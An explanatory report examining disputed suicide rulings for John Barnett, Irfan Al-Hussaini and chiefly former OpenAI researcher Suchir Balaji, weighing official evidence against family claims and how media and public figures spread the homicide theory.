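A California coroner can also hold an inquest, a public hearing with or without a jury. The coroner must then summon everyone who the coroner or jury believes knows something about the facts (Public.Law's *Government Code section 27499*). Officials such as the attorney general, the district attorney or a police chief can require an inquest, but a family can only ask for one. Relatives can also go to court, but judges are generally reluctant to replace an examiner's judgement with their own. Ohio's procedure is clearer, since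 a county court can hold a hearing and order the coroner to change a ruling.

The family may not need to change the death certificate. A ruling on the manner of death isn't legally binding, so a prosecutor can still bring a murder charge after a suicide ruling, and relatives can still sue someone they hold responsible.

### John Barnett and Boeing

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, reported safety problems there. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration upheld some of his concerns about missing defective parts. He also brought a retaliation case against Boeing. In March 2024, while he was in Charleston to give evidence in that case, he was found dead at 62.

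The Charleston County coroner ruled the death a suicide, though its timing led many people to suspect murder. In May 2024, after investigating for about two months, city police also concluded that it was suicide. They cited a locked vehicle, a note, and hotel footage, phone records and forensic tests that didn't point to anyone else's involvement. His medical records described long-term stress and anxiety. A locked vehicle or a note might not be enough alone, but somebody who staged the death would have had to fake or evade all of this evidence. His lawyers said they had seen no sign that he would take his own life, but people often hide suicidal thoughts from those around them.

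Barnett's family sued Boeing in federal court in March 2025, alleging that years of harassment by the company had caused his post-traumatic stress and depression, and that his suicide was a foreseeable result. They did not argue that anyone had murdered him.

A coroner can't answer that question by examining a body. Under the definitions above, the manner of death would probably remain suicide even if the family proved everything it alleged. The medical examiners' guide allows a homicide ruling when someone frightens a person to death, but generally only if the person collapses within minutes, so years of pressure at work would not qualify.

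In court, the family would have had to prove that Boeing acted wrongfully, that its conduct made Barnett ill and that the illness led to his death. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are not liable, but many make exceptions when a defendant's wrongdoing caused a mental illness. The evidence would have come from emails, colleagues, doctors and Barnett's own testimony. Suicide usually has several causes, so Boeing could have pointed to causes other than its conduct. The two sides settled in 2025, and no court decided whether the company had contributed to his death. Anyone in the United States who needs support can call or text 988.

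### Irfan Al-Hussaini

On July 22, 2026, police in Palo Alto, California, responded to a report of a possible suicide. Irfan Al-Hussaini, a 32-year-old senior data scientist at the chip company Nvidia, died eight days later, according to his family. Santa Clara County's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. Hindustan Times' *The Sudden Death of an Nvidia AI Prodigy Leaves Behind Bitter Accusations* (2026) reported that authorities had found no evidence of foul play.

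Al-Hussaini's relatives dispute how thoroughly his death was investigated. At a press conference outside Palo Alto City Hall on September 17, they called for a full investigation that would consider new evidence. They say the police refused to open an active investigation unless the county medical examiner directed it, according to KQED's *Nvidia AI Researcher's Family Demands Answers After His Death* (2026). No published report seems to describe Al-Hussaini as a whistleblower.

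If the police did say this, they were describing a choice. California law specifies when the medical examiner must alert the police, but it doesn't require the police to wait for an alert. Detectives can reasonably give weight to a medical finding, especially if they have seen nothing suspicious themselves. But the medical examiner depends partly on what the police collect, so there is a risk that each office relies on the other. The family can avoid this by giving its evidence to both.

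## What did the investigation of Suchir Balaji's death find, and what does his family dispute?

San Francisco's medical examiner ruled that Suchir Balaji, a 26-year-old former OpenAI researcher, died by suicide in November 2024. His parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, believe that somebody killed him. The ruling still stood in early December 2026, and the authorities have not named a suspect. Officials have published much more about Balaji's death than about Al-Hussaini's. Anyone in the United States who is struggling can call or text the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline at any hour.

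### October to December 2024

Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after about four years. On October 23, the New York Times published an interview in which he accused the company of breaking copyright law, and he set out the argument in an essay on his website. His parents hadn't known he planned to go public.

Ramarao last saw her son on November 7, when they hiked and talked about his career, according to Garfinkle and Schwartz. On November 18, lawyers for the New York Times named him in a court filing as one of several people who might hold documents relevant to the newspaper's copyright case against OpenAI. He spent his birthday, November 21, backpacking on Catalina Island, near Los Angeles, with friends from high school. His parents last heard from him the next day, when he returned home, spoke briefly to his father on the phone and texted his mother.

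On November 25, Ramarao went to Balaji's apartment and knocked, but nobody answered. She reported him missing to the police the next day. Police, paramedics and the building manager then entered the apartment and found his body, and the paramedics pronounced him dead at 1:20 p.m.

His official date of death is therefore November 26, but his body had begun to decompose, so he probably died earlier, perhaps by several days. The medical examiner's office did not publish an estimated time of death. To rule out a visitor completely, investigators would need camera and key records for up to four days.

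The San Jose Mercury News first reported the death on December 13. Fortune (2024) reported the next day that the medical examiner's office had told CNBC the death was a suicide, and that police said they had found no evidence of foul play. Neither agency gave a detailed explanation for another two months.

### The official findings of February 14, 2025

On February 14, 2025, the city released two documents. The San Francisco Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's 13-page *Cause and Manner of Death Report* (2025) contains an investigator's report, an autopsy report and laboratory results. *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) describes the other document, a four-page letter from the police chief, Bill Scott, and the medical examiner's executive director, David Serrano Sewell.

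Most of the main findings in the table come from the medical examiner's file. The key records and video come from the joint letter, as reported in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Ruled a Suicide by Autopsy Report* (2025).

| Official finding | What it supports | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The only door was dead-bolted, and the fourth-floor windows opened about four inches | Nobody left after the shot | Whether someone else had a key |
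| No forced entry or disturbance | No break-in or struggle | Whether he let someone in |
| Key records and video showed nobody else entering | He was alone | Whether the records covered every entrance and hour |
| He bought the gun on January 4, 2024, and tests matched the bullet to it | The shot came from his own gun | Who fired it |
| Gunshot residue on both hands, and his DNA on the gun | His hands were near the gun when it fired | Whether he fired it, since residue can settle on anyone close by |
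| No other injuries | No fight | Whether a fuller examination would have found a bruise |
| Recent computer searches about brain anatomy | Very little | Why he made them |

None of these findings rules out a second person, but anyone who believes there was one has to explain all of them. An intruder would have had to avoid appearing on the cameras or in the key records, get hold of Balaji's gun, and shoot him without leaving signs of a struggle. They would then have had to lock the deadbolt from outside, probably with another key, since investigators found one at the scene.

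The searches are much weaker evidence. One was for "Total Gray Matter Volume", which sounds like a scientific term, and Balaji's mother has said he was planning a nonprofit that would combine machine learning with neuroscience.

The file also gives two different numbers for his apartment. This is probably a typing error, but the city could easily remove any doubt by confirming that police checked the key records for the right door.

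In the letter, the medical examiner's office and the police each said they had found no evidence of any explanation other than suicide. The letter also calls the evidence of a homicide "insufficient". A lack of evidence for homicide wouldn't by itself establish suicide, so the ruling depends on the evidence that he was alone and that the shot came from his own gun.

### A partial autopsy

The medical examiner's office performed a partial autopsy on the morning of November 27. A pathologist scanned the head and body, did an external examination, and made the few incisions needed to recover the bullet and take blood and urine samples. The office deferred the rest of the internal examination and released the body that afternoon.

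A limited examination was enough to establish the cause of death, which nobody disputes. It was less suitable for a death the family would later call a homicide, because a full autopsy might have found or ruled out hidden injuries before anyone else handled the body. Ramarao says she told the medical examiner's representative on the first day that her son had been a whistleblower. That was a good reason to expect people to question the ruling, though it didn't make homicide likely.

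### Alcohol, amphetamine and GHB

The laboratory measured Balaji's blood alcohol level at 0.178%, more than twice California's legal limit for driving. Bodies can produce some alcohol as they decompose, but the laboratory also found 0.132% in his urine, which makes it likely that he had been drinking. It also found a small amount of amphetamine. A normal dose of prescription medicine could explain this, though investigators found no medication in the apartment.

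Balaji's family is concerned about GHB, a sedative that criminals sometimes use to drug people. If Balaji had GHB in his blood because someone gave it to him, he might have been unable to resist an attacker. But the medical examiner's office said GHB can also build up naturally during decomposition, according to NewsNation's *Family of dead AI whistleblower Suchir Balaji speaks out*.

The laboratory results fit that explanation fairly well. Two measurements of GHB in his blood gave about 54 and 67 milligrams per litre, and the laboratory reports GHB in samples taken after death only when it is above 50. It reported none in his urine, where a dose taken well before death would usually show up. He could still have taken a dose shortly before he died, and the urine sample was small and in poor condition. The family told NewsNation that it was having more tests done privately, but it doesn't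 seem to have published the results.

### The private autopsy and the wound's path

Ramarao hired Joseph Cohen, a forensic pathologist, to perform a second autopsy in mid-December 2024. His full report does not appear to be public, but the family's January 2025 court petition describes its main findings, and KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower sue San Francisco over son's unexpected death* quotes the petition. Cohen described the wound as "atypical and uncommon in suicides" because of the bullet's downward path, and noted a bruise on the back of Balaji's head.

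Cohen and the city's pathologist both found that the bullet entered at the front of the head and travelled downward, but they differ over what this means. A wound with an unusual path can still be self-inflicted. Kevin Rooney, the family's lawyer and a former prosecutor, told NewsNation that he did not believe the death was a suicide, but he also said of the angle, "It's not impossible to do."

Balaji's parents had earlier said the private autopsy showed that he was shot in the back of the head, from an angle he could not have managed himself. Cohen's findings, as described in the petition, contradict their claim about where the bullet entered. When the parents described the private autopsy as evidence of homicide, their lawyer said he "would not characterize it as conclusively proving murder".

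The bruise is a discrepancy, because the city's pathologist recorded no injury apart from the gunshot wound. It would be important evidence if it came from a blow from behind, but Balaji was found lying on his back on the bathroom floor, so he may have hit his head when he fell. The first pathologist had also cut into the back of the neck to recover the bullet, and decomposition can discolour skin. Cohen examined the body about three weeks after the death, so he may have found it hard to tell these causes apart. Photographs from both examinations might help, but the medical examiner's file lists no tissue samples from the first one.

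The distance of the shot could also help show whether Balaji fired the gun, because he couldn't have fired it from beyond his own reach. The medical examiner's file gives no distance. The pathologist saw no clear powder marks on the skin but wrote that decomposition might have hidden them.

### Blood and hair in the bathroom

Ramarao said in December 2024 that she had seen "signs of a fight in the bathroom" and blood that worried her, according to PetaPixel's *Parents of Dead OpenAI Whistleblower Refuse to Believe It Was Suicide* (2024). The medical examiner's investigator reported no disturbance anywhere in the apartment.

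The family then sent photographs of the apartment to Dinesh Rao, a forensic pathologist who had worked for Jamaica's government. In a 28-page initial report, which Garfinkle and Schwartz reviewed, he wrote that some of the blood spatter did not seem consistent with suicide and that some hair did not seem to be Balaji's. He also asked whether police had taken fingerprints.

Rao had not visited the apartment. An expert can notice a strange bloodstain in a photograph, but can't easily tell from it whether it shows the whole pattern or whether someone had moved or touched things before it was taken. Hair is even harder to interpret, because a visitor could have left it weeks earlier. The family was having a hair sample tested in February 2025, according to Futurism, and no result seems to be public.

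His question about fingerprints is fair, because the medical examiner's file records Balaji's DNA on the gun but includes nothing about fingerprints or whether police found anyone else's DNA. If police tested for another person's DNA, publishing the result could answer one of the family's more useful questions.

The family also commissioned a bloodstain analyst, a firearms consultant in Michigan and a toxicologist. The San Francisco Standard obtained their reports and compared them with police body-camera footage and building records. It concluded that the footage and records did not support many of the family's key claims, according to Hoodline's *New Evidence Rattles OpenAI Whistleblower Death Story In San Francisco* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the investigation. For example, blood was largely confined to the bathroom, which makes a struggle that moved through the apartment unlikely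 but is weaker evidence about what happened inside the bathroom.

### His mood, and the absence of a note

Balaji's parents point out that he left no note, and the medical examiner's file doesn't mention one. The absence of a note has little bearing on the ruling, because most people who die by suicide don't leave one.

They also describe him in the petition as "upbeat and happy" on the Catalina trip. Two friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that they had noticed nothing wrong, though one added that "you can never really tell with these sorts of things". The group was planning another trip, to Alaska, and Balaji was working on a new project.

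The medical examiner's investigator recorded a more mixed account from Ramarao. According to the file, she said her son had recently been under significant stress, had quit his job and was looking for a new one, but that as far as she knew, he had never attempted suicide or expressed suicidal thoughts. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since someone can be under stress and still enjoy a holiday with friends. Stress about work also doesn't explain a suicide by itself.

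The petition and the file conflict more directly over whether anyone asked Ramarao about her son. The petition alleges that no officer or medical examiner's representative did, even after she said he was a whistleblower. Yet the file's section on witness interviews contains her answers. She may have volunteered the information, or somebody may have spoken to her later. Body-camera footage could settle this if an officer recorded the conversation.

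The file lists no interview with the friends who spent his last days with him. One of them told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the police never called. This is a serious weakness in the investigation, because those friends could have told the police what mood he was in, whether he was afraid of anyone, and why he owned a gun. One friend said Balaji's gun didn't seem unusual, since two others in the group owned guns for recreation and self-defence.

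Ramarao told NewsNation that her son wrote in his journal that he was a "credible threat because of New York Times". She reads this as a sign that he was in danger. He may instead have meant that his criticism threatened OpenAI's business, which wouldn't show that anyone had threatened him. The family could help readers judge by publishing the whole entry with its date.

### Cameras and other ways in

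In January 2025, Ramamurthy showed a KQED reporter the doors to his son's building and said that someone could have got in through several of them. That may be true, but it explains only how a stranger might have entered the building, not the apartment, which had one door.

The police say electronic key records and security video show no sign of anyone else entering the apartment, as SFist's *Medical Examiner's Office Says Autopsy Confirms That OpenAI Whistleblower Died By Suicide* (2025) reported. Ramarao disputed this on X the day after the city released its findings. She wrote that police had "never retrieved CCTV footage from leasing office", according to The Week's *How did Suchir Balaji die* (2025).

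According to Ramarao's petition, police officials informally told the family's lawyers that detectives had reopened the case to look at the building's recordings. The detectives could have watched the video without taking a copy. Ramarao could then be right that they never retrieved it, and the police could still be right about what it showed. But a copy would let someone else check the police's conclusion.

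NewsNation obtained footage of Balaji leaving his building and returning with a food delivery, and his parents said he looked normal. The Standard later reviewed key-fob records and found no sign that anyone else had entered during the critical period. This reporting is valuable because it came from outside the police, but it still depended on the building's equipment having worked properly.

A published list of the cameras, the areas they covered and any gaps in the recordings would make the official case much easier to check. The building's key records should also show whether a manager or maintenance worker had a key that left no electronic trace.

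### How quickly officials reached a conclusion

The petition alleges that, 40 minutes after officials found Balaji's body, a representative of the medical examiner told Ramarao that her son had died by suicide. The official times suggest a longer gap. Paramedics pronounced him dead at 1:20 p.m. *What Really Happened to Suchir Balaji* (Sampath, 2025) reports that Ramarao learned at about 3:20 p.m. that there was a body in the building, and that officials had called the death a suicide by 4:00 p.m. The 40 minutes therefore seem to run from when she learned about the body.

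The first conclusion still came very quickly, and it must have come from the scene alone, because the medical examiner's office didn't receive the body until 4:12 p.m. The autopsy took place the next morning, and KTVU reports that the office reached its ruling the same day. The toxicology report is dated December 24, almost four weeks later.

A locked apartment with the owner's gun inside would lead most investigators to suspect suicide. Some later tests could have contradicted that view, but they matched the bullet to Balaji's gun and found gunshot residue on his hands. These results don't make up for any interviews that investigators didn't conduct in the first week.

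Officials also handled the family badly. According to the petition, the representative gave Ramarao a description of her son's injury that doesn't match the autopsy, told her she should not see his body, and handed her the keys to the apartment. Ramamurthy later complained that officials at first announced a suicide without saying that his son had died of a gunshot wound. The parents received a conclusion within hours but waited 11 weeks for the reasons, so their distrust is understandable even if the conclusion is right.

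### The records petition

After the private autopsy, Ramarao's lawyers wrote to the police, the medical examiner and the city administrator to ask for a criminal investigation. According to the petition, they never received a formal response. The lawyers also tried and failed to get the police incident report.

On January 31, 2025, the parents sued for records under the California Public Records Act. They did not ask the court to rule on how their son had died. Jen Kwart, a spokesperson for the city attorney, called the death a tragedy and said the office would review the complaint once it was served.

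Rooney accused the city of giving contradictory reasons for its silence. He told KQED that officials first said the investigation was closed but released no report, then said they couldn't release one because the investigation was open. The police told Fortune that the case had "remained open since its inception". Rooney accepted that investigators sometimes need to keep details private, but said they should at least have told the family in general terms what they were doing.

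The city released the joint letter and the medical examiner's file two weeks after the parents sued. Garfinkle and Schwartz had already reported on February 8 that a letter was coming soon, so the petition may have sped up the release but probably wasn't the only reason for it. Rooney told India Currents that he appreciated the information but considered the investigation "far from complete". He said he would ask for more, including the officers' body camera footage.

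No court decision on the petition appears to be public. Reporters from the Standard had seen body-camera footage by January 2026, but it isn't clear whether that was connected to the petition. No court seems to have reviewed the suicide ruling itself, in this case or a later one.

### Errors in accounts of the case

The New York Times's lawyers named Balaji and several other current and former OpenAI employees as custodians, meaning people they thought held relevant documents. A custodian may never testify, although Balaji had said he was willing to. The most common mistake is to call him a key witness against OpenAI, as NewsNation did.

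Calling Balaji a "key witness" suggests that the lawsuit depended on him. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, told Fortune that The New York Times would probably have used Balaji's testimony "for color". Balaji's essay was already public, and OpenAI would normally have kept his work files after he left.

Other errors are easier to correct:

- KTVU described Balaji as an OpenAI employee when he died, but he had left about three months earlier.
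- India Currents quotes officials as saying that he bought the gun in January 2023. The medical examiner's file gives January 4, 2024.
- His parents told NewsNation that he bought it for protection around the time he left OpenAI. He actually bought it about seven months before he left and more than nine months before he spoke to the press. He may still have wanted protection, but not from the consequences of an interview he hadn't yet given.
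- NewsNation reported that the family had sued the city to dispute the suicide finding. The January 2025 petition sought records.

### The parents' aim in 2026

Balaji's parents are working full-time to challenge the suicide ruling. They hired a former FBI agent as a private investigator, attended the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI to draw attention to their son's case, and planned to meet policymakers in Washington about protecting whistleblowers, according to Wang (2026), in *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling*. Her May 26, 2026 report for the television station KGO seems to be the most recent detailed account of their campaign.

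Ramarao told Wang that she ultimately wanted to prove her son's death was a homicide and bring whoever was responsible to justice. She and her husband told NewsNation that they believe professionals killed their son because he was about to reveal something illegal in the AI industry. They have published no evidence that identifies a killer or shows what he was about to reveal. Shortly after his death, Ramarao said she wasn't "pointing fingers" at OpenAI. The company said in January 2025 that it was heartbroken by Balaji's death and had offered to help the police.

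The family's immediate goal is to have the medical examiner change the manner of death from suicide to undetermined. They would have to persuade the office that the evidence for suicide isn't strong enough, but they wouldn't have to prove that anyone killed him. Because the recommended confidence for a suicide ruling is 70%, serious new doubts could justify a change even if suicide remained the most likely explanation.

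The evidence made public so far doesn't seem to cast much doubt on the official finding. The family's best criticisms concern things the authorities didn't do or didn't publish, such as a full autopsy, interviews with his friends and a clear account of the video. These gaps are good reasons to ask for more work, but they aren't evidence that another person was in the apartment. The locked door and the key records still strongly suggest that no one else was there.

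The parents told Wang that they had new findings, some about ballistics, that had emerged as recently as that month. Wang's report doesn't describe them. A finding that the gun was too far away for Balaji to have fired it would seriously undermine the ruling. Another expert opinion that the bullet's path was unusual would add much less, because the medical examiner already knew the path when the city released its findings.

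The family can send a full ballistics report to the medical examiner and ask for an amended ruling. Persuading the police to reopen the case would be harder, because they said in the joint letter that they would do so only if there were grounds to charge someone with a crime and the legal time limit had not expired. California has no time limit for prosecuting murder, so the main obstacle is showing grounds for a charge. By early December 2026, neither office had announced a change, and the ballistics findings did not appear to be public.

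## How do families and journalists shape what the public believes?

A family that doubts an official ruling can keep asking questions after the authorities have closed the case. It can't seize evidence or make anyone talk, so it depends on money, hired experts and publicity. Suchir Balaji's parents have used all of these, and their campaign has brought his death far more attention than most deaths ruled suicides get.

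### What a family can and can't do

The Balajis began by raising money for a private investigator. Rodgers reported in *Congressman Ro Khanna calls for 'full and transparent' investigation* that an online appeal had collected more than $81,600 by January 15, 2025. About 100 people came to a vigil in late December that was also a rally for a new investigation. Sarah (2025), a reporter for the public broadcaster KQED, described the parents taking calls from media around the world at all hours.

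This kind of pressure can produce evidence that benefits everyone. The city probably would not have written a four-page public explanation if nobody had been asking about the death. Relatives may also know things that detectives don't, such as who visited and what the person was afraid of. The family of the Nvidia data scientist Irfan Al-Hussaini travelled to Palo Alto to look into his death themselves, according to KQED.

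But a family also decides which of its findings to release. Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, told Tucker Carlson that a private autopsy indicated that a murderer had shot her son. That month, the family declined to show the autopsy to the Mercury News, whose article ran in The Star as *OpenAI whistleblower’s death fuels ‘conspiracy theory’ boosted by Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson* (2025). Relatives can have good reasons for keeping such a report private, including a lawyer's advice. But the pathologist's findings, as the family's court petition later described them, were much weaker than what Ramarao had told Carlson.

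Grief can affect how people read ambiguous evidence. A parent who can't imagine her son harming himself will naturally see a bloodstain or the absence of a suicide note as a sign of murder. She may be right, and she may notice a real mistake that a tired investigator missed, but someone without her stake in the answer should check what she finds.

Paid experts don't fully solve this problem, because the client chooses what evidence they see and whether anyone else reads their reports. Hoodline reported that the San Francisco Standard had found the family spent significant sums on consultants. People who donate to prove a murder may also be unhappy with a report that finds no sign of one. An anonymous person launched a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or a news story, supposedly to fund the parents' legal effort.

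One of Balaji's friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the constant news made it hard to make sense of what had happened. Most of the acquaintances they interviewed would speak only anonymously because of the conspiracy theories, as would a copyright lawyer who thought Balaji had misunderstood the law. Two of the friends had no opinion on how he died but still wanted a more thorough investigation, a reasonable position that got little attention in the online argument.

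### How the homicide claim spread

On December 29, 2024, Ramarao posted on X that her son's death was a "cold blooded" murder and asked for an FBI investigation. She wrote that his apartment had been "ransacked" and that "Private autopsy doesn't confirm cause of death stated by police", as quoted in Futurism's *Grief and Justice*. She probably meant the manner of death, since both autopsies agree on the cause. Nearly 3 million people viewed the post. Elon Musk replied, "This doesn't seem like a suicide."

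Carlson interviewed Ramarao for more than an hour in an episode released on January 14, 2025. The caption called her son "likely murdered". Within hours, a computer scientist in Turkey with 35,000 followers had posted a version of the claim that added a culprit. The next day Musk, who had 213 million followers, shared a post by an account with a million followers that left out the word "likely".

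During the interview, Ramarao said she hadn't heard back from Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress. Carlson picked up his phone on camera and said he was texting Khanna. On January 15, Khanna wrote to Ramarao on X that "given your very serious concerns about foul play" the FBI or another appropriate agency should conduct a full and transparent investigation. He later told Fortune that what she told him when they spoke had inspired him to speak out.

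Khanna asked for another investigation but didn't say that anyone had killed Balaji, and he could want one while still thinking that the first was right. But KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower want outside investigation of their son's death* told viewers that the parents now had a congressman's support, which could easily sound like an endorsement of their theory. The FBI would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Local police normally handle murders, but killing someone to stop them from testifying in a federal case is a federal crime, which may be one reason the family emphasises that Balaji was a witness.

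By mid-January a reader could have heard the claim from Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao; the broadcaster Tucker Carlson; Elon Musk; and Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress. The three men's involvement followed from Ramarao's, so it was not independent support for the claim. Carlson had interviewed her, Musk had replied to her post and shared clips of her interview, and Khanna was responding to her concerns. None of the three published any evidence of his own.

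Carlson raised the death again when he interviewed Sam Altman on September 10, 2025. Altman said he had read everything he could about the case and that "it looks like a suicide to me" (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2025, *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory*). When Carlson asked why, Altman mentioned that Balaji had bought the gun himself, NDTV reported. Carlson replied that Balaji was "definitely murdered, I think", and cited Ramarao's claims about a struggle and cut camera wires. Altman objected that he was being accused of murder.

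Altman's opinion shouldn't count for much, because he runs the company Balaji criticised and was relying on the same public record as everyone else. A reporter could at least check Carlson's claim about the wires, though it is hard to reconcile with the police saying they watched the building's video.

A few hours after the interview, Musk posted, "He was murdered." Nine months earlier he had said only that the death didn't seem like a suicide. He had become more certain even though the main public evidence to appear in between, the city's file, supported suicide.

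### Musk's quarrel with OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, left in 2018 and now runs a competitor. He has sued the company over its change from a nonprofit to a commercial business, and he and Altman regularly insult each other online. This history gives him a motive to believe the worst of OpenAI. That is a reason to want evidence for his claim about Balaji from someone else, though it doesn't make the claim false.

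The lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in 2026. Balaji's parents attended, and Ramarao told Wang that they went both to support Musk and to raise awareness of their son's case. On May 18, Fortune (2026) reported that the jury had quickly and unanimously found that Musk sued too late. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The verdict, which Musk said he would appeal, provides no evidence about how Balaji died.

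An ally like Musk can bring a family an audience it couldn't reach alone. But people who dislike him may dismiss the family's reasonable questions along with his posts, and readers may suspect that the parents are helping him in a commercial fight. Ramarao said soon after her son's death that she wasn't blaming OpenAI, but that became harder to see once she was in court supporting the company's main opponent.

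Before the facts were known, Musk and Carlson had both cited an earlier San Francisco death, the 2023 killing of the technology founder Bob Lee, as proof that the city was overrun with violent crime. A jury later convicted a technology consultant whom Lee knew.

The parents' policy work is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on proving a homicide. They have started a foundation in their son's name, which plans to offer scholarships, and they want stronger protection for whistleblowers and for witnesses in court. The federal witness protection programme mainly serves people who testify about organised crime and other serious offences, so an engineer with documents in a copyright case would almost certainly not qualify. Such people may not need physical protection, since threats against them seem to be rare, but many could use protection from being fired or sued.

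### Checking claims and repeating them

Some reporters tested the family's claims. Garfinkle and Schwartz asked the expert who had interpreted photographs of the apartment whether he had ever been there, and he hadn't. They also tried several times to reach the pathologist who performed the private autopsy, but he didn't respond. The Standard checked the experts' reports against police footage and building records.

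Other outlets repeated the family's claims. Firstpost's *Missing pen drive, no CCTV cameras* (2025) presented the family's suspicions as "shocking revelations". Mac Ghlionn's Spectator article, *My son was murdered after whistleblowing on OpenAI*, put the mother's belief in its headline and stated that Balaji had "exposed the company's systematic theft of copyrighted work", as if a court had already decided the copyright dispute. Readers who accept that statement will think someone had a motive to kill Balaji before they see any evidence that he was murdered.

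| Claim | Where it appeared | What a check found |
|---|---|---|
| The building had no cameras | Firstpost | The Standard's investigation drew on surveillance video from the building, according to Hoodline |
| The apartment was ransacked | Ramarao's posts | The medical examiner's investigator saw no disturbance, and the Standard found blood largely confined to the bathroom |
| Balaji was a key witness | Mac Ghlionn and Wang | He was one of at least 12 people the New York Times thought had useful documents, according to Rodgers |
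| ChatGPT suspiciously failed to recognise his name | Some of the family's supporters | The chatbot said its knowledge ended in 2023, before he spoke out |

Reporters who doubted the homicide claim were sometimes careless too. In January 2025 the Mercury News quoted Nolan Higdon, a lecturer who studies propaganda, calling the claim a "baseless conspiracy". The police had released no details by then, so he had grounds to call it unproven, but not baseless. ABC7 News reported in February that the medical examiner "says there was no foul play", but in its official letter the office said only that it had found no evidence of any explanation other than suicide. Lichtenberg and Roytburg disclosed that generative AI had helped write the first draft of their article and that an editor had checked it.

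Higdon's better point is that people can profit from a murder mystery whether or not there was a murder. Some people on X earn more when more users engage with their posts, and podcasters sell advertising. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs journalism ethics at a Santa Clara University centre, told the Mercury News that the police's near-silence after their quick first finding had given the family cause for concern. The city could have answered many questions in December by confirming that the door was locked from the inside, but it waited until February, when millions of people had already heard another explanation.

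### Guidance on reporting suicide

The World Health Organization's 2023 guide for media professionals advises journalists to avoid describing the method or location of a suicide, attributing it to a single cause, or romanticising it. It also recommends keeping the word "suicide" out of headlines where possible and telling readers where to find help. Many style guides now prefer "died by suicide" to "committed suicide" because "committed" suggests a crime. In the United States, anyone in distress can call or text 988.

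There is good evidence that news coverage can affect suicide rates. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled earlier research in a 2020 review in the BMJ, a medical journal, and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. They found no clear increase after general reporting on suicide, so the advice to journalists is to cover the subject carefully rather than avoid it.

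This guidance is harder to follow when the family says the death was a homicide. A journalist can't assess a claim about a wound without mentioning the wound, and if she leaves out every physical detail, readers have to trust either the police or the parents. The guidance is also written for deaths whose manner is undisputed. Ramarao told Carlson that her son "lost his life for a cause" and called him a martyr. Those words are a mother's tribute if he was murdered, but if he died by suicide, they present his death as admirable to other unhappy young engineers, which the guidance is meant to prevent.

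A reasonable compromise is for journalists to publish a detail only if it helps readers judge the dispute, to explain what it can and can't prove, and to keep it out of the headline and photographs. They could report that the only door was locked from the inside, but not publish a close-up of a bloodstained floor, which few readers could interpret and many would find upsetting.

Reporters should also avoid attributing a suicide to the person's whistleblowing. "He spoke out, and a month later he was dead" describes the timing accurately but implies a cause that nobody has established. The same caution applies to people who accept the official ruling and blame OpenAI for pressuring him.

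### How surprising is one death?

Many people think the timing of Balaji's death is too unlikely to be a coincidence, and national mortality data can help test that intuition. Roughly 30 of every 100,000 US men aged 25 to 34 die by suicide each year, according to recent figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The risk over two years is therefore about 60 in 100,000, or 0.06%.

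One such man has a 99.94% chance of not dying by suicide in two years. For 100 such men whose risks are independent, the chance that none dies by suicide is 0.9994^100, or about 94.2%, so the chance of at least one suicide is about 5.8%. For 1,000 men, it is about 45%.

| Number of men | At least one suicide in two years | At least one in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 0.25% |
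| 1,000 | 45% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 22% |

The estimated odds of a suicide depend almost entirely on whom we count. Someone who suspects murder might choose a dozen well-known critics of OpenAI and the month after Balaji's interview, and get odds of about 1 in 3,000. Someone who doesn't suspect murder might choose 10,000 people who have worked at AI companies and a period of two years, and conclude that at least one suicide was nearly certain. Both calculations are correct, but both people chose their group after learning who had died.

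American women of this age die by suicide about a quarter as often as men, so the figure for 1,000 women over two years is about 14% rather than 45%. Most lab employees have degrees and high incomes, which generally go with lower suicide rates, but some whistleblowers are under severe stress. Nobody has measured the rate among people who criticise AI labs, and the group is probably too small for a reliable estimate.

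The 1 in 3,000 figure isn't the probability that Balaji died by suicide, which also depends on the chance of a homicide in the same group and month. That chance is small too. Homicide is among the leading causes of death for American men of this age, but very few of those killings look like a suicide behind a locked door. Evidence from the apartment can therefore change the odds far more than the choice of group. The calculation is useful mainly for answering people who treat the coincidence as proof.

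### Authenticating documents and protecting sources

A reporter who receives a document from a family or an insider first needs to check that it is real and complete. For a private autopsy, she can ask the pathologist to confirm that he wrote it, request every page, and have an independent expert compare it with the official file. She should be wary if the family will only read passages aloud.

Company documents need similar checks. When Vox investigated OpenAI's exit agreements, it obtained documents from several former employees and compared the signatures with what executives had said. Suppose the engineer who noticed a skipped cyberattack test gives a reporter the lab's test log. The reporter could compare its format with older logs, check the dates against the model's release, and look for a second employee who has seen the original. If the second employee only heard about the missing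 test from the engineer, the reporter still has only one source.

She also has to ask the company for its response, which can expose the engineer. In 2017 the Intercept, a news site, showed a leaked National Security Agency report to the government to check that it was genuine. Investigators noticed creases suggesting that someone had printed the report, and found that six people had done so. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. A judge sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

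A safer approach is for the reporter to ask the lab whether it ran a cyberattack test before releasing the model, without sending or describing the log. The reporter can also publish the relevant lines as typed text instead of an image of the page, which may contain hidden marks or a layout unique to one employee's copy. The reporter and the engineer should agree in advance on what the article may say about the engineer, because even an accurate description such as "a person on the five-member team" would probably get her caught.

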